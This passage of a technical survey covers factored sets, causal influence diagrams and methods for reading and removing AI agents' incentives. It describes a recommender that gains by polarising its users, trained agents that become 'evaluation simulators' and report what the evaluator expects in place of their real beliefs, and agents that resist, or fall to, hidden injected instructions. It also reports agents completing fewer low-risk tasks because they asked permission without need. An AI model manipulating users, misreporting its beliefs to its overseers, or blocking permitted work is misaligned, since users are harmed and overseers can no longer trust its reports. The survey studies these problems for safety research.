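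2. *The product condition*: if we take the values of the factors in H from one outcome in E, and the values of the remaining factors from another, the resulting outcome is also in E.

The product condition, which does not involve V, ensures that learning E does not link any factor in H to a factor outside it. If E contains every outcome, the condition always holds, and the definition gives the ordinary history.

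Garrabrant and colleagues show why the condition is necessary with two coins, conditioned on their being equal, so that E = {00, 11}. Once we know the coins match, we can infer either one from the other, so they should not count as orthogonal given E. But if we required only sufficiency, we could say that X depends only on the first coin and Y only on the second. Their histories would then be disjoint, which would make the coins orthogonal given E.

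Sufficiency alone would not give a single smallest set. Given that the coins match, either coin is enough to determine X, so {X} and {Y} are both sufficient. Their intersection is empty, and an empty set of factors cannot determine X.

The product condition solves both problems. If we combine the first coin of 00 with the second coin of 11, we get 01, which is not in E. So {X} fails the condition, and {Y} fails for the same reason. The history of each coin given E is therefore {X, Y}, and the coins are not orthogonal. If we instead learn only that the first coin shows heads, E is {10, 11}, and mixing these outcomes always gives an outcome in E. The history of Y is then still {Y}, while the history of X is empty because we already know its value.

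V and W are *orthogonal given a variable Z* if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value are disjoint. For example, the coins are not orthogonal given their sum S. S = 0 and S = 2 each leave only one outcome, so all histories are empty. But S = 1 leaves {01, 10}, and mixing these outcomes can produce 00 or 11, so both coins have the history {X, Y}. As shown earlier, this is also the value of S at which the coins stop being independent.

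Conditioning can also make variables orthogonal. In the earlier illustrative chain of noisy copies, A → B → C, the factors are A and two error bits, R for the first copy and N for the second. Without conditioning, the history of A is {A} and the history of C is {A, R, N}. They share the factor A, so A and C are not orthogonal. If we learn that B = 1, then either A = 1 and the first copy was correct, or A = 0 and it was wrong. This links A and R, so the history of A becomes {A, R}. C now depends only on whether the second copy was correct, so its history becomes {N}. The same holds if B = 0. A and C are therefore orthogonal given B, whatever the error rates.

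The definition also handles variables that are functions of other variables. Given both coins, S is independent of D, the report of at least one head, but the coin graph failed to show this. In the factored set, knowing both coins leaves a single outcome, so all conditional histories are empty and S and D are orthogonal given the coins.

### The fundamental theorem

A distribution *makes the factors independent* if the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its parts, one from each factor. For the coins, this allows any bias in either coin but no connection between them. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem links orthogonality to probability:

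*V and W are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent.*

The theorem serves the same purpose as the one for d-separation, but V, W and Z can be any variables on the set, including functions of one another. Conditional independence means that P(v, z)P(w, z) = P(v, w, z)P(z) for all values. This is the usual definition written without division, so it also applies when z has probability zero.

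If we know the factors, we can use the theorem to work out which independences any such distribution must have. To infer the factors from data, we must also assume that the independences we see are not coincidences. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant says this kind of inference makes most sense for a trial we can repeat very many times.

### The proof through polynomials

Garrabrant proves the theorem by turning events into polynomials. Each part of each factor gets a symbol. For the coins, let a₀ and a₁ stand for tails and heads on the first coin, and b₀ and b₁ for tails and heads on the second. An outcome is the product of its symbols, and the *characteristic polynomial* of an event is the sum of its outcomes. (The coin polynomials here are illustrative.)

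| Event | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|
| any outcome | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) |
| the first coin shows heads | a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = a₁(b₀ + b₁) |
| the coins match | a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ |

If we replace each symbol with a probability, the polynomial gives the probability of the event.

Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible pieces in only one way, apart from constant multiples. Characteristic polynomials break down especially simply because no symbol appears more than once in a term and every coefficient is 1. If a characteristic polynomial is the product of two polynomials, all the symbols of a given factor must be in the same polynomial. The possible splits then correspond exactly to the sets of factors that meet the product condition. The polynomial for "the first coin shows heads" splits into a part for each coin, but the polynomial for "the coins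 match" does not split, which reflects how the two results depend on each other once we know they match.

Let Q(z) be the polynomial for the event Z = z, let Q(v, z) be the one for V = v and Z = z together, and so on. The proof shows that orthogonality and independence are each equivalent to the equation

Q(v, z)Q(w, z) = Q(z)Q(v, w, z) for all v, w and z.

*From orthogonality to independence.* Suppose the histories of V and W given z are disjoint. Then Q(z) is a product pq, where p contains the symbols for the history of V and q contains all the others. Adding the information that V = v changes only p, say to p′, and adding W = w changes only q, say to q′. The left side of the equation is therefore p′q × pq′, which equals the right side, pq × p′q′. Replacing the symbols with any probabilities for the factors gives conditional independence.

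*From independence to orthogonality.* Suppose V and W are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. The equation then holds for all positive values of the symbols, since we can rescale any such values into probabilities. Polynomials that agree for all positive values are identical, so the two sides are the same polynomial.

Now suppose the histories of V and W given some z had a factor in common. Let p be the irreducible piece of Q(z) that contains this factor's symbols. Since p divides the right side of the equation, it also divides the left. Because p is irreducible, for every v and w it must divide either Q(v, z) or Q(w, z). If p failed to divide Q(v, z) for some v and Q(w, z) for some w, it would divide neither term for that pair, which is a contradiction. So p must divide Q(v, z) for every v, or Q(w, z) for every w.

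Suppose it divides Q(v, z) for every v. Then learning V leaves p unchanged, so given z, the remaining factors determine V. The shared factor is therefore not in the history of V, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for W, so the histories are disjoint.

The coins show how the equation can fail. Given that they match, the equation for two heads would require (a₁b₁)² = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)a₁b₁. This is false unless one of the four symbols is zero, meaning that one of the coins always lands the same way. The case of X and M, with no conditioning, is different. For heads on the first coin and a match, the two sides differ by

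a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁).

This is not the zero polynomial, so X and M are not orthogonal. But it equals zero when b₀ = b₁, which is why a fair second coin makes them independent.

### Mayer's reformulation

Matthias Mayer later recast the theory in terms of random variables on a product space and found a second proof, which the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues uses. The proof starts from the effect of changing the distribution of one factor while keeping the others fixed. A factor is *irrelevant* to an event A given an event E if no such change alters P(A | E), provided E has positive probability before and after the change.

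Suppose A and B are independent given E in every distribution that makes the factors independent. The proof first shows that changing one factor cannot alter both P(A | E) and P(B | E). Let P be the distribution before the change and P′ the one after it. Because they differ in only one factor, their average also makes the factors independent, so A and B are independent given E in the average too. Working through the algebra gives

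(P(A | E) − P′(A | E))(P′(B | E) − P(B | E)) = 0.

At least one bracket must be zero, so at least one of the two conditional probabilities stays the same.

A factor could still affect A under some distributions and B under others. To rule this out, suppose that changing the factor alters P(A | E) for some pair of distributions. It then does so for all nearby pairs, so P(B | E) must stay the same for all of them. Along a path from these pairs to any other pair, this condition on P(B | E) is a polynomial equation. It holds at infinitely many points on the path, so it holds everywhere. Each factor is therefore irrelevant to at least one of the two events. The longest part of the proof shows that the history of an event given E contains exactly the factors that are relevant to it, so the two histories have no factor in common.

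This gives history a more concrete meaning, since a factor belongs to the history of an event exactly when changing its distribution can change the event's probability. The 2024 paper also strengthens the theorem by showing that two variables are orthogonal if they are independent throughout some small open region of the distributions that make the factors independent. Independence that persists under every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities therefore comes from the structure. The independence of X and M does not persist under such changes, because any bias in the second coin makes them dependent.

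### Infinitely many factors

Garrabrant would like to extend the theory to infinite sets, partly to describe continuous time. Causal graphs use parents, which have no natural equivalent when there is always another moment between any two. "Before" in a factored set is closer to ancestry, which doesn't require a next step. But Garrabrant does not expect the fundamental theorem to hold for every infinite factored set, and gives a likely counterexample.

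Let S be the set of all infinite strings of zeros and ones, with one factor for each position. Let V indicate whether the string is all zeros, and W whether it is all ones. Any distribution that makes the positions independent gives probability zero to at least one of these two strings. If pᵢ is the probability of a one at position i, the all-zeros string has probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which can be positive only if pᵢ tends to zero. In that case, the all-ones string has probability p₁p₂p₃… = 0.

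An event with probability zero is independent of everything, so V and W are independent in every such distribution. Yet each depends on every position, so it would be odd to call them orthogonal. Someone reading the string could stop at the first 1 and know that the string is not all zeros, but Garrabrant does not count this as needing fewer factors, because all the factors in a history must be specified in advance. The problem does not arise with finitely many positions. With ten fair bits, each of the two strings has probability 1/1,024, but the probability of getting both is zero rather than 1/1,024², so V and W are dependent.

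A history can also fail to exist. Suppose we ask whether an infinite binary string contains only finitely many ones. The first ten positions, or the first million, cannot change the answer, so the set of remaining positions is enough to determine it. But no position belongs to all of these sets, so there is no smallest set that determines the answer.

Garrabrant's 2021 paper considers three ways to define orthogonality for infinitely many factors:

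- Call two variables orthogonal if we can find two disjoint sets of factors, each of which fixes one of them.
- Define the history as whatever all the sufficient sets have in common, even if those common factors are not themselves sufficient.
- Merge the factors into finitely many groups, and call two variables orthogonal if they are orthogonal for some such grouping.

Under the definition based on common factors, the question about finitely many ones has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself, as if it were a constant. Kolmogorov's zero–one law makes this less strange. If the positions are independent, the probability of finitely many ones is either 0 or 1, so the answer is almost certain in any given distribution. Even so, Garrabrant is most optimistic about the definition that merges the factors, and conjectures that only this definition would keep all the rules that conditional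 orthogonality obeys in the finite case.

In an intermediate case, there are finitely many factors, but each may have infinitely many parts. A factor could then be a real number, such as a measurement error. The argument that a smallest set of factors exists still works, so histories exist. The polynomial proof does not carry over directly, but Garrabrant conjectures that the theorem still holds.

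Work on infinite versions has continued since then. A writer known as Diffractor discussed countably factored spaces in 2021, and Mayer discussed measurable factor spaces in 2023. But the 2024 paper defines a factored space as a finite set, so its theorem does not apply to a space with even one factor that can take any real value.

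## The case for influence diagrams: reading an agent's incentives from a graph

Unlike a plain causal graph or a factored set, an influence diagram labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which the decision-maker tries to maximize. The arrows alone can then rule out some incentives, even when the probabilities are unknown. For example, they can show that a system has nothing to gain from changing its users' opinions.

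### From decision aid to incentive analysis

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as a tool for decision-makers, and the arrows did not have to be causal. In 1995 David Heckerman and Ross Shachter gave the diagrams a partly causal reading. They doubted that Pearl's interventions always have a clear meaning, for example when the variable is someone's sex, and used explicit decision nodes instead. They mainly required that everything a decision affects be its descendant. For counterfactuals, they also required everything downstream of a decision to be a deterministic function of its parents. Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that requiring deterministic functions forces modellers to invent relationships they may know nothing about, and that the inventions can change the answers.

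In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* credits them with being the first to combine game theory with Pearl's account of causation.

Most of this work aimed to help people find good decisions faster, for instance by deleting arrows that carry no useful information. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) instead used the same tools to study what a system that optimises an objective would gain from observing or influencing each variable.

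### The diagram and its structural version

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. A *causal influence diagram* is a DAG with causal arrows and three kinds of node: chance, decision and utility. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the variable at its tail when it decides. These variables are the agent's *observations*. From here on, D stands for a decision and U for a utility.

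A *structural causal influence model* adds independent background variables and an equation for every node except the decisions. A *policy* supplies the missing equations by making each decision a function of its observations and, if needed, random noise. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. A policy is *optimal* if it maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

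The clinic example from the discussion of Pearl's graphs can be drawn as an influence diagram. Age is a chance node with arrows to both treatment and recovery, treatment is the decision node, and recovery is the utility node, with a value of 1 if the patient recovers. The physicians' rule is one policy, and it cures 30% of patients. The optimal policy is to give everyone treatment 0, which cures 40%.

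Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition is not enough for incentive analysis. Suppose X always copies the decision D, and U depends on X. The diagrams D → X → U and X ← D → U then give the same distribution under every policy, and both meet the weaker condition. But the agent gains from controlling X only in the first. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to justify requiring every arrow to be causal. Such pairs also matter for restating the theory in terms of factored sets, because X and D carry the same information.

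### Four kinds of incentive

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since otherwise the new information link would create a loop. At the clinic, age has no value of information. Treatment 0 cures everyone whom treatment 1 would cure, so the best possible rate is 40% with or without knowing a patient's age. If treatment 1 instead cured only patients older than 0.7, knowing their ages would raise the best rate from 40% to 70%. (The clinic figures in this section are illustrative.)

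An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy responds to that variable, meaning that some intervention on it would change the agent's decision. This can be desirable, since a system meant to shut down on request should respond to its shutdown button.

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by also choosing the variable's equation. Age has value of control at the clinic, because making every patient younger than 0.4 would let treatment 0 cure them all. But a physician cannot change anyone's age, so value of control is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

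An *instrumental control incentive* takes this limit into account. Start with an optimal policy and give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. Let this change affect the utility, but leave the actual decision and its other effects as they were. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

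It measures whether the decision affects utility by way of X. There is no such incentive on age, because no treatment changes it.

The names for these incentives have varied. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses "control incentive" for the instrumental kind.

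### Reading the incentives off the arrows

The two versions of the clinic have the same graph, but age has value of information in only one of them. So the graph can show whether an incentive is possible, but not that one exists. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

Two of the criteria require a preliminary step. An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision. Deleting the information links from all such observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. The criteria for a single decision D are then:

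| Concept | A graph admits it for X if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | after adding X → D, the decision and the other observations do not d-separate X from every utility downstream of D |
| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | the original graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility |

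Everitt and colleagues apply the criteria to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of education, which in turn affects the grade. The model sees each applicant's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so it is nonrequisite and its information link is removed. The link from the school stays, which leaves a path from race through school to the prediction. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

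Race has no value of information here, since the school already accounts for the connection between race and grades. A designer who checked only for value of information would miss the unfairness. All optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions, exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute.

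Hiding the school from the model removes the response incentive, but the graph then admits value of information for race. If another input correlated with race, the model could use it to predict more accurately.

### Why the criteria are sound and complete

Soundness means that an incentive can exist only if the graph passes the test. For value of information, this follows from d-separation. If an observation gives the agent no further information about the utilities its decision can affect, the expected utility of each decision is the same whatever the observation's value, so some optimal policy ignores it. Everitt and colleagues show that a single optimal policy can ignore all such nonrequisite observations at once. Under that policy, a variable with no path to the decision in the minimal reduction cannot change the decision, so the agent has no response incentive on it.

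The argument for value of control is similar. Changing the equation for X does not change the graph, so the new model also has an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. If X has no path to a utility in the minimal reduction, the change cannot affect the optimal expected utility. For instrumental control, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility.

Completeness means that whenever a graph passes the test, some model with that graph has the incentive. The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove this, because it guarantees only that a variable and a utility are dependent in some model. At the original clinic, for example, recovery depends on age, but knowing age does not change the best decision. The proof therefore has to construct a model in which observing the variable does change the best decision.

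A small example shows how the construction works. Let S and T be hidden variables that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The agent observes W, a copy of S, and C, the product of S and T. Its decision D is −1 or 1, and its utility is T × D, so it should match D to T. The only path from W to the utility that avoids the decision is W ← S → C ← T → U, which is open because the agent observes the collider C. Neither W nor C alone gives any information about T, but W × C = S × S × T = T. With both, the agent always gets a utility of 1, while with only one its expected utility is 0, so W has value of information. The general proof repeats this construction for paths with any number of colliders and also establishes completeness for response incentives.

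For instrumental control, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U = D. If D can be 0 or 1, D = 1 is the only optimal decision. Giving X the value it would have had under D = 0 reduces U to 0, so the incentive exists.

Researchers had known since 1998 that the value-of-information criterion is sound, and two other groups independently showed in 2020 that it is complete. The criteria for response incentives and instrumental control incentives were new, as was a complete criterion for value of control.

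### Several decisions

An analyst can sometimes reduce a problem with several decisions to one with a single decision by assuming a policy for the later ones. For problems that keep several decisions, the main complete result concerns value of information in *soluble* graphs, in which the agent remembers the important past observations. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time, because each deletion can make another link nonrequisite. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound.

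The result does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes decision D and then decision D′, and both affect the utility. D passes the test for being useful to observe at D′. But the agent can adopt a policy that always makes the same optimal choice at D, so remembering the choice adds nothing.

If agents forget important observations, the question of when information is valuable is still partly open. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary, but does not prove that the others are.

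### The recommender and its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues give a content-recommendation example with five nodes. A user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions and the user's later opinions. The system uses the model to choose which posts to show. The posts also affect the later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions both affect clicks, which are the system's utility.

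Every node except the decision admits value of control, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the later opinions.

To see what this means in numbers, suppose that calm posts keep users moderate, that polarising posts polarise them, and that users click on the following number of posts out of ten (the numbers are illustrative):

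| | User is moderate | User is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 4 |
| Polarising posts | 3 | 8 |

The optimal policy is to show polarising posts, which get 8 clicks, while calm posts get 5. If the posts were polarising but the user's opinions were as they would have been after calm posts, there would be only 3 clicks, so polarising posts do better only because they change the user's opinions. Since 3 differs from 8, there is an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

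The proposed solution is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The later opinions then have no arrow to the utility, so the system has no incentive to influence them. With the numbers above, it expects a reward of 5 for calm posts and 3 for polarising ones, so it shows calm posts. The predictions must be based on the user's original opinions, before earlier posts have affected them. One way to achieve this is to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

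This removes the incentive, but the system may still influence its users. If moderate users clicked on 6 polarising posts instead of 3, the redesigned system would show those posts and polarise its users as a side effect.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues discussed a different remedy, for a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. Such a system could increase its reward through self-fulfilling prophecies, such as predicting a bankruptcy that then happens because investors believed the prediction. The remedy, Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, flips a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it turns out to be correct. The graph for heads has no arrows into the reward, and the graph for tails has no arrow from the answer to the world, so the system never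 has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the recommender's redesign in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment, such as political opinions, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily cause harm there. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To compute it, the designer works out how the delicate variables would have developed under a default action and scores the real action as if they had developed that way. Rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' preferences is a special case.

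In a toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1. A short route gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. If the person's position is treated as delicate and they stay on the path by default, the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to the delicate variable.

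The paper also tests the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open challenge.

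Experiments also cannot in general determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. But an approximation still removes the incentive if the value it uses for the delicate variables does not depend on the agent's action.

### What the graph leaves out

The criteria do not measure the strength of an incentive. If polarised users clicked on 5.1 polarising posts instead of 8, the recommender would gain only 0.1 clicks over showing calm posts, but the graph would be the same. A graph can also admit an incentive that the agent does not have, as in the original clinic. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested adapting Meek's theorem about d-separation to show that almost all probability distributions produce the incentives a graph admits, which would make the clinic an exception.

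A single diagram also handles changing causal relationships badly, for example when one event determines which variables affect each other later. Decision trees are more flexible in such cases but much less compact.

The analyst must also know the graph, which is easier for AI systems than for most subjects because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a principle for deciding which variables should contribute separately to utility. On this view, once we fix a variable's direct effects, its non-ancestors should make no further difference to its value. For example, if we know whether an antibiotic will relieve the symptoms and whether it will cause an adverse reaction, a risk factor for that reaction tells us nothing more about the value of giving it. Vassend uses the principle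 in an algorithm that builds influence diagrams from causal information.

Finally, the theorems describe optimal policies, but real systems are rarely optimal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system honestly report its beliefs, including those about things its developers cannot observe. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for each of them.

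Developers can reward only what they can evaluate. In one example, an agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer makes no mistakes on 1,000 training examples. An agent that reports its own belief and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict can both score 1,000. Their answers differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper calls the second agent an *evaluation simulator*.

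The main theorem states that a training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if:

- the training objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does on some other distribution;
- the strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output any of them.

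The proof compares a utility function that rewards the most probable true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two have the same optimal policies throughout training, so an agent that optimises agreement everywhere is robustly capable on the training distributions. An indifferent strategy may therefore output such an agent.

The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers use the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that the agent is not mistaken about its own observations. But the proof depends mainly on the indifference assumption. Once we grant it, the proof requires only that one capable agent is not honest. The theorem does not establish how likely such an agent is, and it does not rule out methods that favour honest agents by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability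 methods to provide feedback.

By a second theorem, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. This theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the decision affects only the utility. It relies on a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that sufficiently robust agents must have learned an approximate causal model of their environment.

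Levine illustrates that result with an agent choosing between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one can work. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and notes the value of α at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only if the variable is 1, and treatment B only if it is 0. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, for example, then 0.4 times its estimate of A's effectiveness equals 0.6 times its estimate of B's, so it treats A as 1.5 times as effective as B. But this inference assumes that we know the agent's utility, which is uncertain after training.

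That uncertainty also limits the four criteria. The utility node in a designer's diagram is the training objective, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal that matched it during training. If predicted and actual clicks always agreed in training, the redesigned recommender might learn to pursue actual clicks, and the incentive to change opinions would return.

### Diagrams as prompts

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have language-model agents draw influence diagrams of their own tasks. Before acting, the agent lists the chance, decision and utility nodes and connects them, while a program checks the graph for cycles and other structural errors. The agent receives the diagram as text, uses it to reason about consequences, and can update it after each step.

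The tests used models from 2024. With GPT-4o, the method outperformed existing safety prompts on three benchmarks:

- On high-risk tasks on a simulated phone, the agent refused 80% of the time, 54 percentage points more often.
- When asked to run or write harmful code, it refused in 47% of cases instead of 31%, and attacks succeeded in 42% instead of 54%.
- On a set of explicitly harmful tasks, it refused 87% of the time, 13 points more often.

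Updating the diagram mattered most on the phone, where many risks appeared only during the task. Without updates, the refusal rate there was 37%.

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer low-risk phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. The agents read their diagrams as structured descriptions of possible consequences and used none of the incentive criteria, so the results do not test the theorems. The comparisons with ordinary safety prompts also do not show whether the causal arrows helped, or whether any detailed list of consequences would have worked as well.

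In ten tasks where a message or post contained hidden malicious instructions, GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven tasks with the method and in one without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them in only one task, and Qwen2.5-72B resisted them in three with or without a diagram. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the instructions.

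## Finding agents by experiment with mechanised causal graphs

Drawing an influence diagram requires knowing which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals. In an AI system with several interacting components this may not be obvious, and a wrong label leads to wrong conclusions about incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding the labels by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

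A firm, for example, sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. An observer who looks only at what the rock does could mistake it for an agent. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to an earlier definition, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by giving it a goal. They add that the definition cannot handle a single yes-or-no choice, because a description of that choice is already too short to compress.

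### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as chosen with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse must choose without knowing where the cheese is. Let D be its choice, X its new position, and U its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph is D → X → U.

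Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if the mouse slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. Changing p to 0.25 instead, so that the mouse usually slips, has the same effect.

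| p | q | Going right succeeds | Going left succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If p = 0.5, the choice makes no difference, wherever the cheese is. An experimenter who moved the cheese but always kept p at 0.5 would see no response, and might wrongly conclude that the mouse did not care about cheese. The experiment therefore has to cover many settings of the ice.

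The mouse also has to know about the change. If someone puts the cheese on the left in a single trial without warning, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese only if it slips, which happens with probability 0.25. If the cheese stays on the left over many trials, the mouse can learn to go left.

### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

A *mechanised causal graph* has two kinds of variable. D, X and U are *object-level* variables. Each has one *mechanism variable*, written mech(D), mech(X) or mech(U), which determines how it depends on its object-level parents. For the mouse, mech(X) is the value of p, mech(U) is the value of q, and mech(D) is the mouse's decision rule.

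Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because an agent's decision rule responds to other mechanisms. In the mouse's graph, the arrows mech(X) → mech(D) and mech(U) → mech(D) run from the mechanisms behind the decision's consequences to the decision rule. The object-level graph must be acyclic, but mechanisms may form loops, as when two players each adapt to the other's strategy.

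Mechanised causal graphs allow two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention sets a variable in one trial, after the agent has settled on its decision rule. A mechanism intervention changes how the variable gets its value in every trial, so the agent can adapt its rule.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues use *structural mechanism interventions*, which make a variable ignore its object-level parents. For example, an experimenter could give the mouse cheese with probability 0.5 wherever it ends up. An arrow mech(W) → mech(V) is a *terminal edge* if it passes two tests:

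1. mech(V) can still respond to mech(W) when W's children ignore W.
2. mech(V) stops responding to mech(W) when V's children ignore V.

The arrow mech(U) → mech(D) passes both tests. It passes the first because U has no children, so the test changes nothing. It passes the second because the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is if its choice doesn't affect its position. The arrow mech(X) → mech(D) fails the first test, because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice once the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position.

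### The discovery algorithms

Algorithm 1 constructs the mechanised graph from experiments:

1. Pick two variables W and V, of either kind, and fix all the others by intervention.
2. Change W. If this changes the distribution of V for at least one setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat for every ordered pair.
3. Check that each object-level variable has an arrow from exactly one mechanism, and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If either check fails, report an error.
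4. Test each arrow between mechanisms to see whether it is terminal.

Algorithm 2 turns the result into an influence diagram:

1. For each terminal edge mech(W) → mech(V), label W a utility and V a decision.
2. Label all other object-level variables as chance nodes.
3. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them.
4. Remove the mechanism variables.

For the mouse, the only terminal edge is mech(U) → mech(D). The algorithm therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node, which matches the example's original diagram. If X causes Y and Y causes Z but no mechanism responds to another, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

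### s-reachability

We can also work in the opposite direction and predict the arrows between mechanisms from a finished influence diagram, using a criterion from Koller and Milch's work on games. To test whether a variable V is *s-reachable* from a decision D, we add a new parent to V. V is s-reachable if D and its parents do not d-separate this new parent from the agent's utilities downstream of D. The new parent represents V's mechanism, so the criterion tests whether knowing how V works could help the agent choose a rule for D.

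For the mouse, adding a parent P to X creates the path P → X → U. D does not block this path, so X is s-reachable from D. The same is true of U. Under the assumptions in the next subsection, the arrow mech(V) → mech(D) exists exactly when V is s-reachable from D. The arrow is terminal when V is one of the agent's own utilities and a directed path leads from D to V without passing through another of those utilities. Algorithm 3 uses these rules to add the mechanisms back to an influence diagram.

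### The correctness theorem

The theorem states that applying Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 to a system of agents returns its true influence diagram, under five assumptions:

1. Directed paths connect each agent's decisions and utilities into a single group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Agents always choose optimally given what the others do, whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes. This implies that they know about the changes.
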